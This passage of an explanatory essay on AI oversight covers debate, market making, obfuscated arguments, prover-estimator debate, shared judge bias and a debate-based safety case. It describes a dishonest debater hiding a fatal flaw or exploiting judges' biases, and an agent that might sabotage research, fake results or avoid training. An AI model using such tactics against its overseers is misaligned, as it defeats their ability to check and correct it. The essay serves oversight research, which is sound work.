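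Demski accepted this. Honest arguments must therefore at least sometimes have no convincing defeater. Such an argument acts as a base case, because the exchange can stop there. A reader of the post gave an example of what may happen without one. Speaker A talks for 10 minutes, B takes 20 to explain why A is wrong, A takes 40 to reply, and each speech convinces the judge at the time. At that rate, ten speeches would last about 170 hours, and the judge would still expect another reply.

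Demski suspected that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing reply to almost anything. He hoped that honest replies would be easier to find, so that models would learn them first and would have no easy way to begin lying well. This hope depends on how training goes, since perfect players would find both kinds of reply. He acknowledged that it would be hard to become confident in such assumptions.

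### Market making

Hubinger proposed a different contest in *AI safety via market making* in 2020. One model, the market maker, predicts what a person will believe about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the trader, writes the argument that will change this prediction the most. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again, and the two repeat these steps. Finally, the person reads all the arguments and answers the question. Training rewards the market maker for predicting this answer and the trader for how far each argument moved the prediction.

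For example, if the market maker gives "yes" a 70% chance and an argument lowers this to 40%, the trader's reward is 0.3. Once no argument can move the prediction, the prediction should match what the person would believe after hearing every relevant argument. Developers then discard the trader and use the market maker to answer questions.

Shah objected that market making would be weaker than debate if the person had to check everything. Suppose the question is what a long list of numbers adds up to, and the person can add only two numbers at a time. A debate can halve the list each round, so 1,024 numbers take about ten rounds. In market making, the trader would have to go through the whole list.

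Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the market maker's predictions on other questions. Hugh, playing the person, would accept only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is s, because the market maker predicts a for its first half and b for its second half, and a + b = s.

He then showed by induction that if the trader can't move any prediction, every prediction is right. If the market maker were wrong about a list with one number, the trader could point to the number and move the prediction, so those predictions must be right. For a longer list, we can assume that the predictions for all shorter lists are right. The only argument that Hugh accepts quotes the predictions for the two halves, which are right, and adds them correctly. If the market maker predicted any other sum, the trader could use this argument to move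 the prediction.

For the list 3, 8, 4, 6, the market maker already predicts sums of 11 for the first half and 10 for the second. If it predicts 20 for the whole list, the trader quotes those two numbers and Hugh adds them to get 21. One argument is enough however long the list is. Hubinger thought the method extended to every problem in R, well beyond the PSPACE limit for ordinary debate.

The proof works because each half is shorter than the list. Hugh's decomposition is strict if he accepts only arguments from the two halves. If he also accepts subtraction from a longer list, wrong predictions can support each other, as in Shah's example where 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8. The market maker's predictions then play the same role as the table in amplification. Hugh trusts entries he can't check, and they may depend on the one he is trying to correct.

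Shah also worried about the start of training, when most of the quoted predictions are wrong. The trader can quote a wrong prediction, and Hugh then gives feedback as if it were correct. Barnes noted that even if the market maker is often right, a long chain of quotations is likely to contain a mistake, so training doesn't necessarily reward the right answer. Hubinger suggested sometimes running the procedure on the quoted questions too.

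### Does the market settle?

The trader may have a reason to keep the market's prediction changing. Shah imagined Hugh estimating the number of heads among 100 coins when he can look at only one coin at a time. Hugh counts the heads he has seen and assumes that half the remaining coins are heads, so each coin the trader reveals changes his estimate by half a head. If the trader always reveals every coin, the market maker can predict the final count from the start, and the trader earns nothing. But if the trader sometimes reveals nothing, the market maker can't predict which coins Hugh will see, and the trader earns something each time it reveals one.

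Hubinger replied that a trader would do this only if it took into account how its own habits affect the market maker's predictions. His proposal needs a trader that optimizes only for the next change in the prediction. He suggested ways to encourage this in training but acknowledged that nobody knew whether they would work.

Some questions may also take too long to settle. One commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question people have argued about for centuries and are still far from settling. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the market maker learns to predict whatever the person believes at that point. Hubinger intended to continue until the person's view stopped changing. He said a trained model's behavior on a question that takes longer than any it had seen in training would depend on unknown facts about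 neural networks.

A prediction can also be stable but wrong. Another commenter imagined the output "Run out of the room!" The person runs out without reading the remaining arguments, so nothing can change the prediction.

### The 2025 experiments

In November 2025, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues tested a simplified version of market making in *From Competition to Coordination*. The same language model played both roles. As market maker, it gave a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. As trader, it wrote one sentence to move that number as far as possible without making up information. The exchange ended when the last three numbers were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten judgements.

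They ran this with 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, and compared the final judgement with the first. The table shows each model family's average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Questions | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
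| ETHICS, common sense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 20.1 points on the justice questions, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 3.5 points on the common-sense ethics questions. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Medium-sized models tended to gain most, perhaps because they could follow the arguments but still had many mistakes to correct. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, though in some set-ups debate produced larger gains over its own starting point.

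These results suggest that a model can often improve an answer by reading objections to it. They are much weaker evidence about Hubinger's proposal, because nobody trained the models to play the game and the market maker predicted the right answer instead of a person's final view. The trader also couldn't quote predictions on other questions, so the experiment left out the step that can reintroduce loops.

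The stopping rule also allows an exchange to end before the market has settled. If the market maker's first three numbers are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, they are close enough together for the exchange to stop, and the final judgement is "yes". Three more steps of the same size would bring the number down to 0.4 and change the answer to "no".

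## Can a decomposition that ends still give a wrong answer?

If an overseer removes every loop and every endless chain from a decomposition, the questions have exactly one set of answers, but these are the answers Hugh gives, including his mistakes. If the result depends on 1,000 steps, and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, then ten steps are wrong on average, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

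A wrong step doesn't always change the final answer. An error in the fare to Alaska is harmless if Bali would have been chosen anyway. But in a proof or a long calculation, one error can make the answer wrong.

### What voting can repair

Repeated voting kept a million-step puzzle solution free of errors, and it works here too if the mistakes are independent. The table shows the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right when several copies answer each step by majority vote. In the last column, one in ten mistakes is shared by every copy.

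| Copies voting on each step | All mistakes independent | One mistake in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 37% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 37% |

In the last column, extra votes soon stop helping because they remove only independent mistakes. HCH is especially vulnerable to shared mistakes because it consists of copies of one person. If Hugh wrongly believes that a passport only has to be valid on the day of travel, a hundred copies of him will believe it too, and a vote among them won't correct the mistake.

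AI systems may have the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training could make the outputs of AI researchers more correlated than those of human researchers. Whoever combines the research could then count the same evidence several times and reach an overconfident safety assessment, even if each piece of research is correct. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate and similar methods have no good way of combining correlated evidence.

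### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also plant a mistake on purpose. Barnes and Christiano introduced structured rules for their physics debates, but in December 2020 they described how a debater could still use an obfuscated argument, which hides one fatal error among many plausible steps.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge because it is hard to factor. Both debaters can show quickly that it isn't prime, without finding a factor. One test uses the fact that dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by an odd prime n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5.

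The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. In a slightly simplified version of the argument, he splits the numbers up to its square root into two halves and claims that neither half contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this, but she can't tell which one without knowing roughly where the factor is. She picks a half at random, he splits it again, and after about 1,024 rounds they reach a single number. That number almost certainly isn't a factor, so the judge rules for the dishonest debater.

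This debate narrows at every step and ends on a claim the judge can check. But the honest debater still loses, because to win she would have to solve a much harder problem than the original question.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the two sides' arguments look very different and the honest debater might persuade the judge that testing for primes is easier than finding factors. They worried more about physics, where they believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied, including puzzles about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In the ball puzzle, the honest debater ended up doubting every part of the argument equally, as if she knew only that the conclusion was false.

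They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and claim:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. Splitting each claim again with another uncertain statement gives four claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

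The judge can't simply reject every argument that an opponent says contains an unknown flaw, because a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about an honest argument that is long and depends on many steps. But if the judge ignores these complaints, obfuscated arguments win.

The problem is probably common because experts often know things they can't prove step by step to a layperson. A physicist may trust an approach because it has worked on many similar problems. In a debate she has to replace that experience with an explicit argument, which may be very long and include steps she has never examined.

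Amplification has the same weakness. Its tree may contain questions that the model can't answer, and an overseer can't always tell such a tree from a sound one without expanding all of it. HCH would not be misled by the argument about RSA-2048, because one of its countless copies would test the right factor. A trained model doesn't have that many copies, so it can fail to approximate HCH even when every question in the tree has a definite answer.

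### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make the debaters write everything down. In the original theory of debate, the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against an opponent who can use exponentially many.

The debaters give up recursion in return. Alice has to produce a complete argument that a person could judge, and Bob looks for an error in it. This works against the dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example, because the honest argument is short and he could never write out a check of every possible factor. But Alice would have to cover every end point of a decomposition tree, and a large tree can have millions. Although the judge might need to answer only one question, the debaters would do all the work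 that recursive debate was supposed to avoid.

### Estimating where a flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
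2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims. Both sides have already agreed on a rule for combining the answers.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. These imply a new probability for the question above.
4. Alice gains if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
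5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process until the judge answers the last one directly. She then gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer.

The payoffs to Alice and Bob are zero-sum, and the stakes rise as the debate approaches the judge. The opening answer is worth up to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of splitting and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. When k levels are left, the comparison in step 4 is multiplied by 1/ρᵏ. The judge's answer counts in full.

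Suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug show that it works. The true answer is yes, ρ is 4, and the judge can assess individual studies, so d is 1. The table shows what an honest Alice receives on average.

| What Bob does | Opening | Comparison | Judge | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Says 20%, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
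| Says 20%, then understates the studies to match | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

Bob saves 0.05 by lying at the start but loses 0.2 later. He can tell the truth about the studies and contradict himself, or keep lying until the judge exposes him. Because the stakes rise, he loses more when he is caught than he gained before.

Now suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob gives this a probability of zero. When she splits the range, he says that exactly one half contains a factor and that each half is equally likely to be the one, which is consistent with his first answer. Alice can pick either half, but she doesn't know whether 50% is too high or too low for it, so her expected gain is zero and Bob wins without knowing where the factor is.

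The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every question in a decomposition that is stable enough for the chosen ρ, telling the truth earns her an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy that Alice might use, some Bob can keep her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by doing more computation. If η is small enough, an Alice who lies on 10% of questions therefore earns less than one who always tells the truth.

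The second part doesn't require stability, so a dishonest Alice can't gain an advantage by choosing a fragile argument. But this part only shows that a suitable Bob exists. The proof first gives him equal probabilities for every possibility, then adjusts them whenever Alice could distinguish his estimates from the truth. Each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. The bound on the size of the resulting Bob contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99.

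### Which arguments are stable?

A decomposition is ρ-stable if, when the answer to each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem incorrect. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

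Consider 99 studies, each of which either supports a claim or doesn't.

| Rule | Studies in support | Errors needed to reverse the result | ρ | Greatest chance of reversal if each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Majority | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 4% |
| Majority | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| All must support it | 99 | 1 | 99 | 99% |

The second and third rows use the same rule, but only the second is a stable argument, because a single bad study reverses the result in the third. A proof resembles the last row. If it has 1,000 essential steps, ρ is 1,000, and an honest Alice may lose or earn almost nothing even though the proof is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs in Lean and debate claims that depend on less exact evidence.

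Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each basic claim. The construction adapts John von Neumann's method of correcting errors by majority vote, so it has the same limitation as voting among copies of Hugh. For example, three reports that all rely on one faulty dataset aren't independent, and the judge may be unable to tell that they share it.

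Barnes praised the theory in the comments but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had always seen the difficulty as telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. She also noted that the original stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate. The corrected definition lets errors grow, but for a chain of essential steps, ρ equals the number of steps, and the method does no better than checking them at random.

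Bob must also be about as capable as Alice. Irving explained in the same discussion that Bob needs to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to navigate an argument in ways that Bob can't defend against.

### A cheaper way to catch Alice

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* keeps the stability condition but simplifies the game. Alice gives her subclaims and her answers to them. Bob calculates ρ, the sensitivity of the result to errors in those answers, and Alice loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he chooses a subclaim at random, giving more weight to the ones that matter more, and the debate continues there.

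If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her claim but most of the 99 don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and will find an error at least about 26% of the time. In general, he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ after d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 300 debates would catch Alice about 99% of the time. Checking every end point of a three-level tree with 99 branches at each split would take 970,299 checks.

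Unlike in prover-estimator debate, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question rather than to an average. Bob doesn't need to judge the subclaims himself, as long as he understands how they fit together.

The paper also proves that no method can do much better if it can only ask the judge questions and read the answers. When every step of a tree has sensitivity ρ, any reliable method needs a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ. The limit might not apply to a method that could look inside human judgement as if it were a computer program, but the paper calls it implausible that anyone could adapt existing techniques to do this.

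### Can models learn to play?

These theorems describe good strategies, but knowing that an honest debater has a winning strategy is not much use if a model can't learn it in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues for this reason that learning should be at the centre of any theory of scalable oversight.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first full training test of prover-estimator debate. They trained Llama models using questions about long passages of text, mostly at one billion parameters, with some runs at three and eight billion. Stronger models judged the final subclaims by majority vote. The estimator learned to match those judgements, and the prover received rewards for finding the estimator's errors.

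Neither role improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training teaches, not to scale alone. Their experiment can't rule out scale as the explanation, because even the largest model was tiny by 2026 standards. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment tested only whether the models could learn the game, not whether the game defeats obfuscated arguments.

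*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a narrower task. Debate helped weaker judges decide what reward a stronger model's answer deserved. The judge sees the problem, the answer and a critic's argument. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four as the overseen model became stronger.

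### When the judges are wrong in the same way

Even a perfectly played debate ends with a person's judgement. Asking several people removes random errors, but not errors they share. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

A dishonest debater can look for such errors. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, one reader imagined people who find cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can phrase them to suit her. Bob's estimates may contradict each other if he predicts these biased judgements, but the judge will mark him wrong if he doesn't. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue. Such bias can corrupt even the full tree of arguments that debate is supposed to approximate.

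In 2025, writing for the UK AI Security Institute, he proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose up to this fraction of the questions and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument holds under every such set of errors.

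The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. Suppose people are wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters may ask very different questions, and people could be wrong about most of those. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

The rule may also give Bob too much power. Suppose he can rewrite 1% of a million answers, or 10,000, and only 500 of the million concern a proposed tram line. He can then overturn all the evidence about the line, so Alice can't win even if every judgement was right. One commenter made a similar objection using questions about whether programs halt. Another asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time could check some judgements, or developers could raise ε until the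 system stopped being useful and then lower it a little. The second method finds roughly the highest ε at which the system is still useful, but it doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

### What a developer would have to defend

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how these assumptions would fit into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The developer trains the agent through debate and runs it in an offline data centre. Each run lasts perhaps 12 hours and replaces one to two weeks of human work. The agent continues to learn from debates during use, and the developer resets the data centre after each run.

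The safety case compares debate with a process called M, which expands every argument and counterargument to its maximum depth and queries simulated human judges about every branch. M would take far too much computation to run, but the depth limit guarantees that it ends. The developer still has to defend the following assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail even though M ends |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step arguments lead to the truth | People may know some truths only from experience, or a debater may use a word differently in different branches |
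| The judges' errors are limited | People may share a bias, or the model that simulates them may misrepresent their views |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as M | Obfuscated arguments may win |
| Small errors don't change M's answers | The argument may be unstable |
| Training finds the best strategies | Training may get stuck, or a model may avoid trying strategies it doesn't want training to reinforce |
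| The agent remains honest in use | New tasks may differ from those in training, or updates may come too slowly |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | A few well-chosen errors may be enough |

Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank. They say nobody knows how to obtain robust evidence that a model has explored its best strategies, and they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts. They conclude that the argument is not very strong with current techniques. A failure of stability would be less dangerous than the other failures, because prover-estimator debate would return no answer to the affected questions. This would make the agent less useful, but instability alone would not make it give false answers.

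The last assumption depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose each run involves 10,000 actions and the agent's error rate is 0.1%. If the errors are spread evenly, each run contains about ten, and the developer has to show that ten bad actions can't sabotage the research. But the average would be the same if 999 runs out of 1,000 were perfect and every action in the remaining one was harmful.
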